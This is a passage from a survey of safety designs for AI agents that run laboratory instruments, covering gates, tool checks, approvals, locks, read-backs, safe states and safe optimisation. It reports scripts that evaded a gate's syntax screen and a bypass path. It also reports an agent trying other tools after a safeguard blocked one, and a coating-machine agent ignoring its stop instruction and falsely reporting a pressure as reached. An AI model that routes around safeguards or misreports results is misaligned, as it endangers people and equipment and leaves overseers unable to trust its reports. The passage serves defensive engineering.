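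The scripts included 631 realistic calibrations, and the gate approved all of them, so the true rate of false rejections (harmless commands that a safeguard blocks) is probably below 0.5% for scripts like these. The rate could be much higher for other kinds of experiment, because the gate is designed to reject scripts whose commands depend on a measurement made along the way, even if the experiment is harmless. The calibrations did not need any such commands.

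*Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?*, a summary from the Maryland laboratory QLab, reports that the gate correctly blocked every unsafe or disallowed request. That result excludes some scripts that evaded the syntax screen and that the gate approved. The study counts these separately, as lying on the boundary of the gate's protection.

### What the operator has to get right

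Wang and colleagues regard many of the approvals on that boundary as correct, because they had left the protection to the operator. The operator is responsible for four things:

- **The numbers.** The gate uses whatever limits the operator enters. If several channels feed one laser beam, somebody has to write a limit for their combined power.
- **The list of devices.** The study describes this case in two ways. According to its account of the design, the gate blocks a script that uses an unlisted device and refers it to a person. According to its account of the attack, unlisted channels are out of scope and pass. Anyone who adopts the software should test this with a harmless channel and make sure that the default is to block.
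- **Settings left over from earlier runs.** The gate judges a script only on the commands it contains, and assumes that an earlier check or a person has covered everything else.
- **Stored approvals,** which the operator has to delete after tightening a limit.

The assumption about earlier runs is reasonable for lasers but would be dangerous in chemistry, where the safety of the next dose depends on what is already in the flask.

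Three gaps remain. The syntax screen cannot recognise every form of a forbidden operation. The simulation does not reproduce every feature of every device, so its record can differ from what the hardware does. A separate path can also run a file without sending it through the gate. The team has left this path open for efficiency and plans to close it. Other builders should close any such path before connecting an agent to real hardware, because it lets files bypass all the other checks.

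### Why one simulated run cannot cover every outcome

Like any dry run, the simulation has to use made-up measurement results. Its simulated light detector, for example, always returns zero, so if the script does one thing when the ion is dark and another when it is bright, the simulation only runs the dark branch.

The same problem can occur with the dosing robot. Suppose a script measures the flask's temperature and adds cold solvent if it is above 40 °C. A simulated thermometer that always reads 25 °C never triggers the addition, so the simulation never tests whether the solvent would overflow the flask.

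Simulating every branch works only for short scripts. A script with 10 yes-or-no measurements can have 1,024 paths, and one with 20 can have more than a million. If a measurement also decides how often a loop repeats, the number of paths has no fixed limit, and no general method can prove that the loop will end. Wang and colleagues therefore vouch only for scripts whose hardware commands do not depend on measurements. The syntax screen rejects any script in which it detects such a dependence.

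In many laboratories the agent can end the script at the measurement and submit the next step as a new script, much as Google's digital twin simulates one block of commands at a time. Each script then has only one path, and the gate checks every script. This adds a delay of a few seconds, which rarely matters when a flask takes minutes to warm up. That is too slow for experiments that must react within microseconds, such as resetting an ion as soon as a detector shows it is in the wrong state, so their limits must be built into the electronics.

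### Deny-lists and allow-lists

A deny-list permits everything it does not name. Wang and colleagues plan to replace theirs with an allow-list, which blocks everything except a fixed set of constructs that the gate can simulate and check. In their data, every script that evaded the screen contained at least one construct that none of the 631 calibrations used, so an allow-list based on the calibrations would have stopped the evasions and passed all the legitimate scripts.

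That comparison is somewhat generous to the allow-list, because its rule was based on the same scripts used to test it. Future experiments will use constructs that the calibrations did not, and the gate will reject them until somebody extends the list. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. An allow-list mainly changes the type of mistake, from running unsafe code to rejecting unfamiliar code. That is usually better in a laboratory, provided that a person reviews the rejections. If the list blocks useful work every day, people will start approving additions without reading them.

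A laboratory can avoid much of the problem by giving the agent a fixed set of commands instead of letting it write code for the instrument. In *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills*, dos Reis and Dravid (2026) give an agent 30 commands for an electron microscope. Every argument has a declared type, and numerical arguments also have a permitted range. The stage can tilt between −80° and 80°, so a request for 95° returns an error and never reaches the microscope. They call this "bounded execution at the tool boundary, not safety", because it does not replace interlocks, operator approval or a model of how the beam damages a sample. They have tested it only on a simulator.

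### Checking each value as the command arrives

The Duke gate checks a whole script in advance, while other designs check each command as the agent issues it. Leutner, Zhou and colleagues (2026) at the University of Mainz describe one such design in *The Agentic AI Kerr Lab*. Their agent, AgentKerr, operates a microscope for magnetic materials. It can write and run its own programs on its side of a trust boundary, but every hardware command must cross that boundary to reach the instruments. A fixed action policy at the boundary limits values, step sizes, waiting times and pulse lengths. A separate access policy controls who may use the instruments.

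Limits on step size and waiting time catch errors that a simple range limit misses. If the allowed range for a magnetic field were, say, −100 to 100 millitesla, a jump from one end to the other would be within the range but might be too abrupt for the equipment. A minimum wait between pulses can give a coil time to cool.

This design also avoids the problem of unsimulated branches. By the time a command reaches the boundary, the measurement has happened and the program has taken one branch, so the policy checks the real value. However, a program can fail halfway, so the system needs a safe way to stop. The Duke gate rejects a bad script before any of it runs, but a command-by-command check may approve nine steps and block the tenth, when the sample is already in place and the heater is on.

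In one of AgentKerr's experiments, the agent had to turn a striped magnetic pattern into skyrmions, which are tiny, stable whirls of magnetisation. It had no set procedure and chose the length of each pulse within the safety limits. The seventh step wiped out the skyrmions, and the agent created them again. The policy protected the microscope as intended, but a permitted pulse can still destroy the pattern on the sample. The same mistake would have ended the experiment if the sample could not be restored.

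Errors can also occur in AgentKerr after the policy has approved a command, because the system operates the microscope by replaying recorded mouse clicks and keystrokes with new values. It then reads the screen to confirm the result. Leutner and colleagues describe the system as work in progress and recommend using a direct programming interface where one exists. They report successful experiments but do not report trying to get a forbidden command past the policy.

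*EAA* (Du, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for X-ray microscopy at Argonne that has its checks even closer to the model. Each tool function checks its own inputs, such as motor positions, and returns an error if a value is out of range, so the agent can correct its request. Users can also require human approval for any tool. Tools that run Python or shell commands require it by default, and they can run in a container, a sealed environment with limited access to files and the network.

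EAA enforces the order of steps less strictly. In a focusing procedure, the agent is supposed to scan a line, adjust the lens and then take an image. If it departs from this order, it gets a warning that it may ignore. During a demonstration, the agent correctly ignored the warning and repeated a scan because the first one showed no usable peak. A soft rule is enough here because the worst outcome is a wasted scan, but "stir before dosing" has to be a hard rule.

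Checks inside tools are quick to write, and their error messages help the agent. But each check covers only commands sent through the tool that contains it. If a developer forgets a range check, or another program sends commands to the same motor, EAA's tools won't stop a bad value.

### One approval for a whole campaign

Requiring a person to approve every command would defeat the purpose of an autonomous laboratory. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) tried a single approval at the start. Their agent at the University of Toronto chose which samples to run through an instrument that separates mixtures and identifies the molecules. A researcher approved the goal, measurement method, injection volume, permitted samples and number of injections, and the agent then worked within these limits without further approval. In the longest stretch without a message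 from the researcher, almost eight and a half hours, it submitted 13 samples.

The agent made 465 tool calls, and the software refused or deferred 12 of them. Six were repeated requests or involved samples already in the queue. Two were attempts to create a campaign that already existed, two conflicted with another session on the instrument, and one came when the queue was full. The last was an attempt to inject a sample before the researcher had switched on the agent's permission to act. Most of these refusals prevented wasted measurements and confusion rather than accidents, so the campaign hardly tested the gate's ability to stop something dangerous. Liu and colleagues point out that their checks are operational and do not assess chemical hazards.

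The campaign also exposed a way around the approval process. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher decided to measure every sample and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the database. The change was harmless, but any limit that people can edit this way is only as secure as the database. People will need to change limits during real work, so the approval process should include a way to do it.

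Approval can also depend on the agent's credentials. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, each key has a capability tier, which is a fixed class of permitted commands. The coating machine's control software checks every command against the tier of the key sent with it.

### Locking the equipment during the check

A check that is correct when it runs can be wrong a second later. The flask in the earlier example holds 20 mL and must stay below 80 mL. Suppose two programs each send a command to add 50 mL. Each reads the current volume, calculates a total of 70 mL, and gets approval, but together they would bring the flask to 120 mL.

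*Safe-SDL* prevents this with a transaction protocol called CRUTD, modelled on the way databases handle simultaneous changes. A request to add reagent would go through these steps:

1. **Create.** The planner submits the request with its reasons, and the software logs both.
2. **Read.** The software locks the pump, flask and stirrer so that no other program can use them, and records their current state.
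3. **Undergo.** A digital twin simulates the addition.
4. **Test.** The software checks the whole simulated course against the limits, because a temperature can spike and return to normal before the end.
5. **Do.** The robot adds the reagent, and the software aborts if the readings depart too far from the prediction.

A final step confirms the result and releases the lock. The second program has to wait until then. It then reads a volume of 70 mL, and the test rejects its request.

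The lock works only on programs that check it. A person can still swap a bottle, and an older script can still send commands directly to the pump. Placing the lock closer to the instrument leaves fewer ways around it. Late in the Toronto campaign, a service on the instrument's computer blocked an injection because somebody was using the instrument through the manufacturer's software. A lock only on the agent's server might not have detected that use.

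Unlike a database, which can undo a half-finished transaction, a robot cannot take reagent back out of a reacting mixture. *Safe-SDL* calls for "appropriate rollback" after an abort, but for many chemical steps the only realistic rollback is a prepared response, such as stopping the pump and cooling the flask. The simulation should test that response before the robot starts. The protocol's design is sound, but like the rest of *Safe-SDL*, it has no published test results.

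### Leaving protection to the layers below

*Lightfall* (Pandolfi, Guenzing and colleagues, 2026) describes a control platform for X-ray experiments that has been in testing at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory since early 2026. The platform's agent has to ask for confirmation before a large motor movement or a command such as abort-and-reset. The user's login determines which tools the agent can call, and a logbook records every action. However, Pandolfi and colleagues state that the agent and its tools are not part of the system that protects people and equipment. That system consists of device controllers, which enforce limits on movement, and independent hardware, which controls radiation and access to enclosures. Both block unsafe commands, whether they come from an agent, a script or a person.

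Lightfall's agent can rewrite the control panels while the system is running, so safety should not depend on software that the agent can change. In one session, a safeguard blocked the agent from renaming a label with its editing tool. The agent then tried two other tools, and when the safeguards blocked those too, it stopped to ask the user. The stakes were trivial, but a rule attached only to the editing tool would not have blocked the other two attempts.

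In the same session, the agent made an error that the lower layers would not have caught. A scientist asked for a panel to control several motors, and the agent matched each name to a device. It flagged one uncertain match but assigned another name to the wrong motor without warning. The scientist noticed and corrected the mistake. Otherwise, somebody using the panel would have moved the wrong motor, and the controller would have allowed any movement within that motor's range.

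Pandolfi and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet have a policy, tested against adversarial prompts, for when the agent can act unattended. They plan to develop one.

### Where to put each check

A low-level check is most justified when a mistake could injure someone or wreck an instrument and a single device can prevent it. Examples are a motor's end stop, a heater's cut-out and the switch on a radiation enclosure. Such checks keep working when the software above them crashes or changes. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, Argonne, 2026) recommends setting limits in firmware or the control system where possible and in tool code otherwise.

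But a device controller cannot detect that two pumps will together overfill a flask, or that a valid command to a power supply will lose every ion. Preventing these failures requires a higher-level gate that has information about the whole apparatus. For older instruments without built-in limits, that gate may be the only protection until someone adds hardware protection.

Checks inside the agent's tools are useful mainly because they give quick, specific errors that help the agent correct itself. They should repeat limits that a lower layer also enforces. A laboratory that can build only one gate should put it where all commands already pass, usually on the computer that controls the instruments, and block every other route. Builders should test any design by attacking it before they rely on it. Of the systems covered here, only the Duke and Maryland gate has been tested with a broad attack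 on live control hardware.

| Design | What it checks | Where | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trapped-ion gate (Wang and colleagues) | Every hardware operation in a simulated run, and a token for the exact call | Between the agent and the control program | Branches the simulation did not run, features it does not model, and pointless experiments |
| AgentKerr (Leutner and colleagues) | Values, step sizes, waiting times and pulse lengths | At the boundary between agent and instruments | Damage to the sample from a permitted pulse, and errors in the replayed clicks |
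| EAA (Du and colleagues) | Ranges of inputs, with optional human approval | Inside each tool | Commands from other programs, and tools without a check |
| Fixed commands (dos Reis and Dravid) | The type and range of every argument | In the server that offers the tools | Beam damage, and harmful sequences of valid commands |
| Campaign approval (Liu and colleagues) | Method, samples, number of injections and availability of the instrument | In the agent's software and on the instrument's computer | Chemical hazards, and limits changed outside the approval process |
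| CRUTD (*Safe-SDL*) | The simulated course of an action, with the equipment locked | In the software that coordinates the laboratory | Wrong data in the simulation, and anyone who bypasses the lock |
| Motor checks (*APEXA*) | Position, limit switches, size of move, speed and duration | In the server that controls the motors | Hazards that do not involve motors |
| Lower layers (Pandolfi and colleagues) | Limits on movement, valid commands, radiation and access | In device controllers and independent hardware | The wrong device, and dangerous combinations of permitted commands |

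## Confirming what a command did and stopping safely

A gate determines whether a command may run, but it cannot confirm what the command did. A valve may stick, a reply may get lost, or a motor may turn without moving anything. The laboratory must therefore measure the result of each command and have a way to stop prepared in case the result is wrong. Two studies from 2026, one of a coating machine and one of a microscope, describe in detail how an agent can lose track of the state of its equipment.

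### An agent at a coating machine

*Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, by Penkov, Fu and colleagues, used a magnetron sputtering system. This machine uses a plasma, an electrically charged gas, to knock atoms off a block of material so that they settle on a glass plate in a vacuum chamber. The agent had to make an X-ray mirror from 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers. The thickness of each pair, called the mirror's period, was meant to be 6.85 nanometres and has to be right to about 0.1 nanometres.

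The agent wrote recipes in the machine's own language and submitted them through a set of 17 tools in three capability tiers. Twelve tools only read information, such as the machine's status and event log. Four check, upload, start or abort a recipe, and one operates a device directly. The agent's key covered only the first two tiers, so the agent could open a valve only through a recipe. The control application enforces the tiers and applies the same interlocks to the agent as to the operators' panels. Nobody has deliberately tried to break these protections. The paper discloses that Penkov owns the company that sells the control software.

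The agent also could not tamper with its own score, because its account could read and write only one project in the laboratory's electronic notebook and a person entered every measurement used for scoring. Before the first run, the researchers set the pass mark as a period within 3% of that of a mirror made from a human-written recipe. They never made that mirror, so they used the 6.85 nm target instead. Without the mirror, the study has no control for the effect of the new recipe format and software.

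| Mirror | Carbon time per layer | Ruthenium time per layer | Measured period | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 133.43 s | 31.26 s | 8.254 nm | 20.5% |
| 2 (same recipe) | 133.43 s | 31.26 s | 8.191 nm | 19.6% |
| 3 | 103.55 s | 37.29 s | 6.695 nm | 2.26% |
| 4 | 103.0 s | 43.3 s | 6.796 nm | 0.79% |

The first two mirrors failed because carbon was building up about 30% faster than the laboratory's records indicated. Given the X-ray results, the agent fitted a simple model:

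layer thickness = rate × (time − 6.07 s)

The 6.07 seconds are a dead time at the start of each layer. With fitted rates of 0.05516 nm/s for carbon and 0.04718 nm/s for ruthenium, the times for the third mirror should give 5.38 + 1.47 = 6.85 nm. The carbon came out within 0.6% of the model, but the ruthenium was too thin. A second correction removed most of the remaining error.

The recipe behind the 20% error had passed every check without a warning because the checks contain no model of the film. Only a measurement of the finished mirror exposed the mistake. The feedback worked well because the error was consistent, with two mirrors from the same recipe differing by less than 1%. The evidence covers four mirrors, one pair of materials and one machine. Neither correction fixed the ruthenium layer that bonds the mirror to the glass, which measured about 13 nm in all four mirrors instead of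 19.7 nm. The agent left that layer's recipe unchanged because it judged the measurement unreliable.

### Success messages, lost connections and old alarms

On this machine, any tool that changes something returns successfully as soon as the control application accepts the request. If an interlock then blocks the action, the refusal appears only in the event log. Several other replies are just as easy to misread:

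| What the agent receives | What may have happened | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| A success message | An interlock blocked the action afterwards | Read the event log and the device |
| No reply, because the connection dropped | The command ran, or it never arrived | Reconnect and read the device |
| A success message for a command in the wrong format | The software discarded the command without logging it, and a power supply stayed off | Measure the voltage |
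| A success message for an abort | The shutdown has begun but needs about 30 seconds | Keep reading until the machine reaches its safe state |
| An active alarm | The fault ended earlier, but no operator has reset the list | Compare the alarm's time with current readings |
| No server | Somebody has disabled agent access, or a key or licence is missing | Ask a person to check |

An abort can take much longer than 30 seconds. If the recipe has opened a dialog box on the operator's screen, the box can stall the shutdown until somebody closes it.

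Penkov and colleagues list sixteen defects from the runs on the real machine, thirteen of which were still open when the experiments ended. Some of them affected the readings. During the first run, no plasma formed because the power supplies were delivering 0 volts. The agent could not detect this because its voltage reading was out of date. A researcher at the machine noticed there was no plasma and ordered an abort. In a later run, the recipe was supposed to wait for a certain gas pressure, but the software accepts the first reading beyond the target, so a brief surge of gas ended the wait before the pressure had settled.

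That same run went through every step with an empty holder. The operator had forgotten the glass plate, and the machine has no sensor to detect it. While preparing for the runs, Penkov also found that the labels of the argon and nitrogen valves were swapped in the configuration file. Reading back the valve's position would not have caught this, because the software would have reported the requested gas's valve as open when the other gas's valve was open.

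The study attributes none of the sixteen defects to the agent, but the list excludes its decisions, some of which were poor. When the control software rejected its uploads, the agent kept querying the machine's status instead of stopping as its instructions required. It also reported that the gas had reached the required pressure when it had not. None of its false statements got into a recipe, but they are a good reason to base the next step on logged measurements rather than on the agent's summary of them.

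### Reading the state back

Zhang and colleagues, in their mostly untested design for an auditable laboratory, distinguish three replies to a command. "Accepted" means that it has joined the device's queue, "completed" that its completion condition is true, and "failed" that the device or the connection cannot complete it. A laboratory should continue only after "completed", and it should define completion by a measurement. The failures at the coating machine suggest the following procedure for every command that changes something:

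1. Before sending the command, record the reading it should produce, the tolerance and a deadline.
2. Send it once, with a unique identifier.
3. Take a new reading, and reject any reading older than the command.
4. Measure the physical effect where possible. For a pump, this is the weight the flask has gained, because the pump's own setting only repeats the request.
5. Require the reading to stay within tolerance for a few seconds, so that a surge does not count.
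6. If the reading is wrong or missing, do not repeat the command. Find out what state the equipment is in, and then continue from there or go to the safe state.

Automatic retries are especially dangerous in chemistry. Suppose the dosing robot adds 0.5 moles of reagent to its one-litre flask, and the connection drops before the reply arrives. If the software treats the missing reply as a failure and resends the command, the flask may hold 1 mol/L of unreacted reagent. By the earlier formula, the reaction could then heat the mixture by 56 K, from 25 °C to 81 °C, which is above the solvent's boiling point of 66 °C. A balance under the flask would show whether the first dose had arrived.

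The coating machine's software avoids this error by repeating only read commands after a lost connection. Zhang and colleagues also propose that software use the identifier to recognise duplicates, and that irreversible operations be marked so that the software can forbid automatic retries. *PUDA* (2026) describes a control system for autonomous laboratories in which the agent looks up the available machines after a disconnection and reads their states and errors. The agent can reset a device only if people have already reviewed a reset command for it.

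A reply can also belong to a different experiment. In *La Agente Óptima*, an agent sends requests for liquid mixtures to a robot that measures the angle at which a droplet meets a surface. The software accepts a measurement only if the mixture named in the reply matches the one requested. Because the messages carry no identifiers, the software also runs one experiment at a time. This is slower, but it prevents a good measurement from being recorded under the wrong mixture.

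### Preparing a microscope tip

Quailbot, software from Cheng and colleagues at Boston College, reads the state back automatically, whereas the agent at the coating machine had to remember to do it. Quailbot connects an agent to a scanning tunnelling microscope, which images a surface by measuring a tiny current between the surface and a very sharp tip. For each action, the operator lists the measurements that should follow it. Quailbot takes those measurements and gives the results to the agent before it can choose its next action. If a measurement fails, the failure stays in the record. Commands that change anything are off until the operator enables them.

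The agents' task was tip conditioning, which means reshaping the end of the tip by applying voltage pulses or pressing it into the surface, until the images show individual atoms. Since the effect of a pulse is unpredictable, each attempt needs a new image.

People first trained the agent much as they would an apprentice, and it stored what it learned as notes and procedures. In its final supervised run, it still needed two messages from the operator. One problem was that it increased the strength of a shaking motion gradually, which made each shake far longer than it had planned, and the readings afterward did not make this obvious.

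Two runs then succeeded without any human message after the initial prompt. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol started with a tip that the researchers had deliberately spoiled. Partway through a scan, the image showed a bump rising towards the tip, so the agent withdrew the tip before the scan finished. Later, it found debris in a patch it had expected to be clean, and moved on with steps 50% longer. The run took 70.8 minutes. The researchers' measure of how clearly the atomic pattern stands out rose from 20.7 to 295.4, and an expert confirmed the result from the raw images.

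In the other successful run, Claude Opus 5 was told in its prompt that the motor that moves the tip across the sample had jammed. It made four short moves of 200 to 500 steps and checked the position after each one. It finished in 116 minutes with a lower score of 79.5, which was still good enough for the expert. GPT-5.4 mini received an identical prompt but commanded up to 3,000 steps at a time and failed. With one run per model, the difference may be partly luck, but disclosing a fault does not guarantee that an agent will adapt to it.

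The agents did worse when nobody disclosed the fault. The agent that wrongly blamed glue around the crystal had a record of the steps it had commanded, but not of how far the tip had moved. It eventually recognised this difference but still did not identify the jam. It also could not have tried the usual remedy, raising the motor voltage (here from 170 to 180 volts), because the operators had disabled that control for safety.

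When the tip had been secretly bent, the agent first reported seeing the atomic pattern, but the operator rejected the claim. The agent then noticed that the current jumped to 3 nanoamperes over a perfectly smooth area. It suggested that a second point on the tip was touching the surface, which fitted its training. It stopped when it ran out of procedures.

In both cases the agent detected a problem and attributed it to a familiar cause. More read-backs might not have helped, because different faults can produce the same readings. A laboratory can limit the damage with a rule that does not require a diagnosis. For example, the software could stop the agent and prompt a person to inspect the motor if two moves in a row cover less than half the commanded distance.

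### When stopping is dangerous

The safe state is the condition equipment should enter when something goes wrong, and it often differs from halting. RABIT, the script checker at the Hein Lab, halts the experiment on every alert, but Wattoo and colleagues warn that halting can itself be dangerous. If the robot arm stops while holding a vial of a volatile substance, someone could bump into the arm. For such cases they suggest a prepared fail-safe response, such as putting the vial back in its rack and withdrawing the arm.

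Switching off the dosing robot's power would stop the pump, which is good, but it would also stop the cooling bath and the stirrer. The reagent already in the flask would keep reacting. Each device therefore needs its own safe state:

| Device | Safe state | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reagent pump | Off | Less reagent is available to react |
| Heater | Off | The flask receives no extra heat |
| Cooling bath and stirrer | Running, on backup power | The reaction continues after the pump stops |
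| Gripper holding a vial | Closed until the vial is in a rack | An open gripper drops the vial |
| Gas supply to a vacuum chamber | Closed | Gas would otherwise flow throughout the pause |
| Field that holds trapped ions | On | Without it, every ion escapes |
| Centrifuge or furnace | Locked until it is still or cool | It stays dangerous after the power goes off |

Nobody had defined a safe state for pauses at the coating machine, so when a fault paused a recipe, no valve closed and the gas kept flowing. The same pressure fault paused five successive runs, and the agent cleared it each time by retrying. During one run, the agent's program ended because its login had expired. The machine continued the recipe because it does not need the agent for ordinary steps. If the login had expired during a pause, the gas could have kept flowing until a person noticed, which would be a serious hazard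 with a flammable gas.

A step may leave a hazard even after it has finished. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026), a proposal for describing experiments in code, points out that correct code can still produce a dangerous hand-over from one device to another, or to a person. If a vessel has been heated, the software has to enforce a cooling period or a maximum temperature before a person or device picks it up.

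Emergency stop buttons also have limits. Agilent's *Emergency stops*, a guide to a robot that handles sample plates, warns that the arm's momentum may keep it moving after someone presses the button. The experiment may also be impossible to resume, so operators should not use the button to pause a run. Agilent recommends a main button that stops the robot and every other device on the same safety circuit at once. A chemistry laboratory then has to decide which devices belong on that circuit, which should include the arm but not the cooling bath.

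The only way to know that a safe state works is to trigger it. The builder can fill the flask with water, then cut the power, disconnect the network and stop the control program in turn, at different steps of the procedure. Each time, somebody should check the position of every valve and measure how long the equipment takes to settle.

### Layers that do not need the planner

Chemical plants separate the system that runs the process from the system that protects it. The protective system, called a safety instrumented system, has its own sensor, logic and way to act, such as a valve that shuts off the feed. Part 1 of the standard IEC 61511 (IEC, 2016) gives requirements for specifying, designing, installing, operating and maintaining such a system, so that people can trust it to bring a process to a safe state or keep it there.

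In Part 3, IEC (2016) gives guidance on how reliable each safety function has to be. The standard grades reliability in safety integrity levels. A function that has to act only occasionally may fail at most once in 10 demands at level 1, once in 100 at level 2 and once in 1,000 at level 3. The guidance covers protection of people and the environment, but companies may also use it to protect equipment, which suits a laboratory with an expensive microscope. The set of documents IEC (2026) published in February still contains the 2016 text of Part 1 with a 2017 amendment. The 61508 Association expects a new edition of the more general parent standard, IEC 61508, in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

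Full certification would be excessive for most research benches, but the arithmetic behind the standard is useful at any scale. Suppose a pump overdoses a flask once a year, an interlock fails to stop the pump in 1 of 10 cases, and a pressure-relief vent fails in 1 of 100. If the failures are independent, an overdose gets past both safeguards about once in 1,000 years. But if a faulty thermometer causes the overdose and the interlock relies on the same thermometer, the interlock fails every time, and an overdose gets past both about once in 100 years. Giving the interlock a second thermometer with its own wiring removes this shared cause of failure.

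An independent layer can be simple. Science Jubilee describes an open-source robot with a crash detector that disables the motors and resets the machine at the first sign that a tool is bending. Putting a tool down would also set off the detector, so the robot's scripts have to switch the detector off first. A mistake in those scripts could leave the robot without crash detection.

Passive pressure relief works without electricity, sensors or software. A common form is a rupture disc, a thin membrane that bursts at a set pressure and lets the contents escape before the vessel fails. The opening has to be large enough for the fastest gas release the reaction could produce, and it has to lead somewhere safe, such as a catch tank. There can't be a valve that software can close between the vessel and the disc, because one wrong command could then block the relief. The disc does not stop the reaction,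 and the batch is usually lost when it bursts.

None of these layers reports a crash of the control computer, so the laboratory also needs a heartbeat, a regular message whose absence triggers an alarm. Sadler and colleagues learned this during development, when somebody working on something else stopped a video service and accidentally stopped the camera recording in their fruit-fly incubator. The experiment lost 51 hours of images before anyone noticed.

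They then divided the work among three programs. A simple script takes a picture every ten minutes, and the operating system restarts it if it crashes. An agent inspects the system once a day and repairs what it can. A separate service receives regular messages from the camera's computer and alerts the researcher's phone when they stop. In a later 26-day run, the recording continued while the agent was logged out for 11 days.

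A phone alert is enough for a camera, but with a hot reactor there may not be time for anyone to respond. Zhang and colleagues propose that a lost heartbeat should block further commands and trigger a prepared safe response. The simplest hardware for this is a watchdog timer, a circuit that switches off the heater and pump unless it receives a signal every few seconds. The program that controls the experiment should send this signal itself, because a separate program could keep sending it while the control program is stuck. The control program should send each signal only after it has taken a new sensor reading.

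### Limiting a heater as it approaches its maximum

An interlock switches a heater off at a fixed temperature. A control barrier function acts earlier, reducing the power as the temperature approaches the limit. *Safe-SDL* recommends running the control barrier function on dedicated hardware near the instruments, so it still works if the higher-level software fails.

Take a small reactor whose heater setting u runs from 0 (off) to 1 (full power). Its temperature T changes at the rate

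dT/dt = −k(T − Ta) + bu,

where Ta is the room temperature, k describes how fast heat escapes, and b is the warming rate from full power alone. The remaining safety margin is h = Tmax − T. The barrier condition is that the margin may shrink by at most a fraction γ of itself per second:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

Since the margin shrinks exactly as fast as the temperature rises, dh/dt equals −dT/dt. Substituting the heater equation gives a limit on the power:

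bu ≤ k(T − Ta) + γ(Tmax − T)

Let k = 0.01 per second, γ = 0.05 per second, b = 3 K/s, Ta = 25 °C and Tmax = 150 °C. At 140 °C the right-hand side is 0.01 × 115 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.65 K/s, so u may be at most 1.65 ÷ 3 = 0.55. If the agent requests full power, the filter sends 0.55 instead. If the agent requests 0.3, the filter passes it unchanged, because it always sends the permitted setting closest to the request.

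| Temperature | Highest permitted setting |
|---|---|
| 100 °C | 1.00 |
| 120 °C | 0.82 |
| 140 °C | 0.55 |
| 150 °C | 0.42 |

At 150 °C, a setting of 0.42 only replaces the heat that escapes, so the temperature stops rising. Full power from 140 °C would have pushed the temperature past the limit in less than six seconds. When there are several limits, such as on temperature and pressure, each adds an inequality, and the command must satisfy them all.

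The filter should log the setting it actually sent and report it to the agent. If the filter reduced the heater's power without telling the agent, the agent would misinterpret a slow temperature rise.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model's numbers. If someone adds insulation and heat escapes half as fast as the filter assumes, the heater can bring the reactor to about 164 °C, 14 degrees over the limit. Late readings are also a problem when γ is large. With γ = 0.5, the filter allows full power until the reading is about 146 °C. If the readings arrive five seconds late, the reactor is at 155 °C by then. With γ = 0.05, the filter starts reducing power at 106 °C, early enough to keep the reactor under the limit despite the same delay. A separate cut-out with its own sensor is still necessary, because if the thermometer reads too low, the filter can allow too much power at any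 value of γ.

### When switching off the heater is not enough

Now suppose that a reaction in the vessel releases enough heat to warm it by 2 K/s. This heat adds to the heater's, so at 140 °C the condition becomes

3u + 2 ≤ 1.65,

which requires u to be at most −0.12. A heater cannot have a negative setting, so no permitted command exists. Even with the heater off, the reactor warms at 2 − 1.15 = 0.85 K/s and reaches 150 °C in about 12 seconds. A larger γ would allow "off" as a valid setting at 140 °C but would not solve the problem, because at 150 °C the reactor would still be warming by 0.75 K/s. An abort that took 30 seconds, like the one at the coating machine, would finish too late.

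The filter therefore has to control the cooling as well. If full cooling can remove 1.5 K/s, it needs to run at a minimum of 23% of its capacity at 140 °C and 50% at 150 °C, with the heater off. Because the cooling is then a safety device, it needs backup power and a flow sensor to confirm that coolant is moving. The filter also has to start the cooling early enough for the cold liquid to arrive in time.

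The filter should also stop the dosing pump, but heat release will fall slowly because the reagent already in the vessel continues to react. With the 8-minute time constant from the dosing example, and ignoring the speed-up as the mixture warms, the reaction would still be releasing heat at more than 97% of its initial rate 12 seconds after the pump stopped. The limit on unreacted reagent therefore has to apply before each dose and be low enough that the cooling can remove the heat the reagent would release.

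## Choosing the next experiment without crossing an unknown limit

A control barrier function keeps a heater below a limit that somebody has already set, but a laboratory can find other limits only by experiment. Nobody can calculate exactly which magnet setting will make a particle beam strike its pipe, or how much thickener a new mixture can hold before it solidifies in a tube. Staying far from such a limit can mean missing the best settings, which are often close to it. *Boundary Exploration for Bayesian Optimization With Unknown Physical Constraints* examined many real-world benchmark problems and found that in all of them the best design lay on the boundary between designs that work and designs that fail.

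In a hypothetical experiment, a pump pushes a mixture through a narrow tube, and the planner chooses the percentage of thickener. More thickener improves the product until the mixture sets and blocks the tube. A sensor measures the pump's pressure, which rises as the mixture thickens. The operators know that the pressure has to stay below 100 kPa, but not what percentage of thickener would push it over that limit.

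### Predictions with a stated uncertainty

The statistical model in Bayesian optimisation is usually a Gaussian process. For each setting, it gives a mean, which is the best estimate of the result, and a standard deviation, which describes how far off that estimate may be. Both rest on the assumption that similar settings give similar results, and the length scale defines how close two settings must be to count as similar. The standard deviation is small near a measured setting. Many length scales from every measurement, the data have almost no influence, so the mean and standard deviation return to roughly the values chosen before any measurements were made.

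Standard Bayesian optimisation often favours uncertain settings because their results might be excellent. Leon, Rivera Orona and colleagues (2026) warn in *Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization and Extremum Seeking for Drift-Tube Linac Tuning at LANSCE* that it can make large, abrupt changes that may be unsafe on an accelerator.

Safe Bayesian optimisation fits a second model to the harmful quantity, here the pressure, and treats uncertainty as a reason to stay away. The planner may try a setting only if

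mean + β × standard deviation ≤ limit,

where β sets the degree of caution. With a limit of 100 kPa and β = 3, a setting with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 15 has a pessimistic estimate of 85, so the rule allows it. A setting with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 20 comes to 120, and the rule refuses it even though the best estimate is well under the limit. More measurements nearby may shrink the standard deviation enough to allow it later.

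If the model is right and its errors follow a bell curve, a setting that only just meets the rule with β = 3 has a 0.13% chance of exceeding the limit. Like the risk from an agent's rare mistakes, this risk adds up over a long campaign.

### How far one measurement reaches

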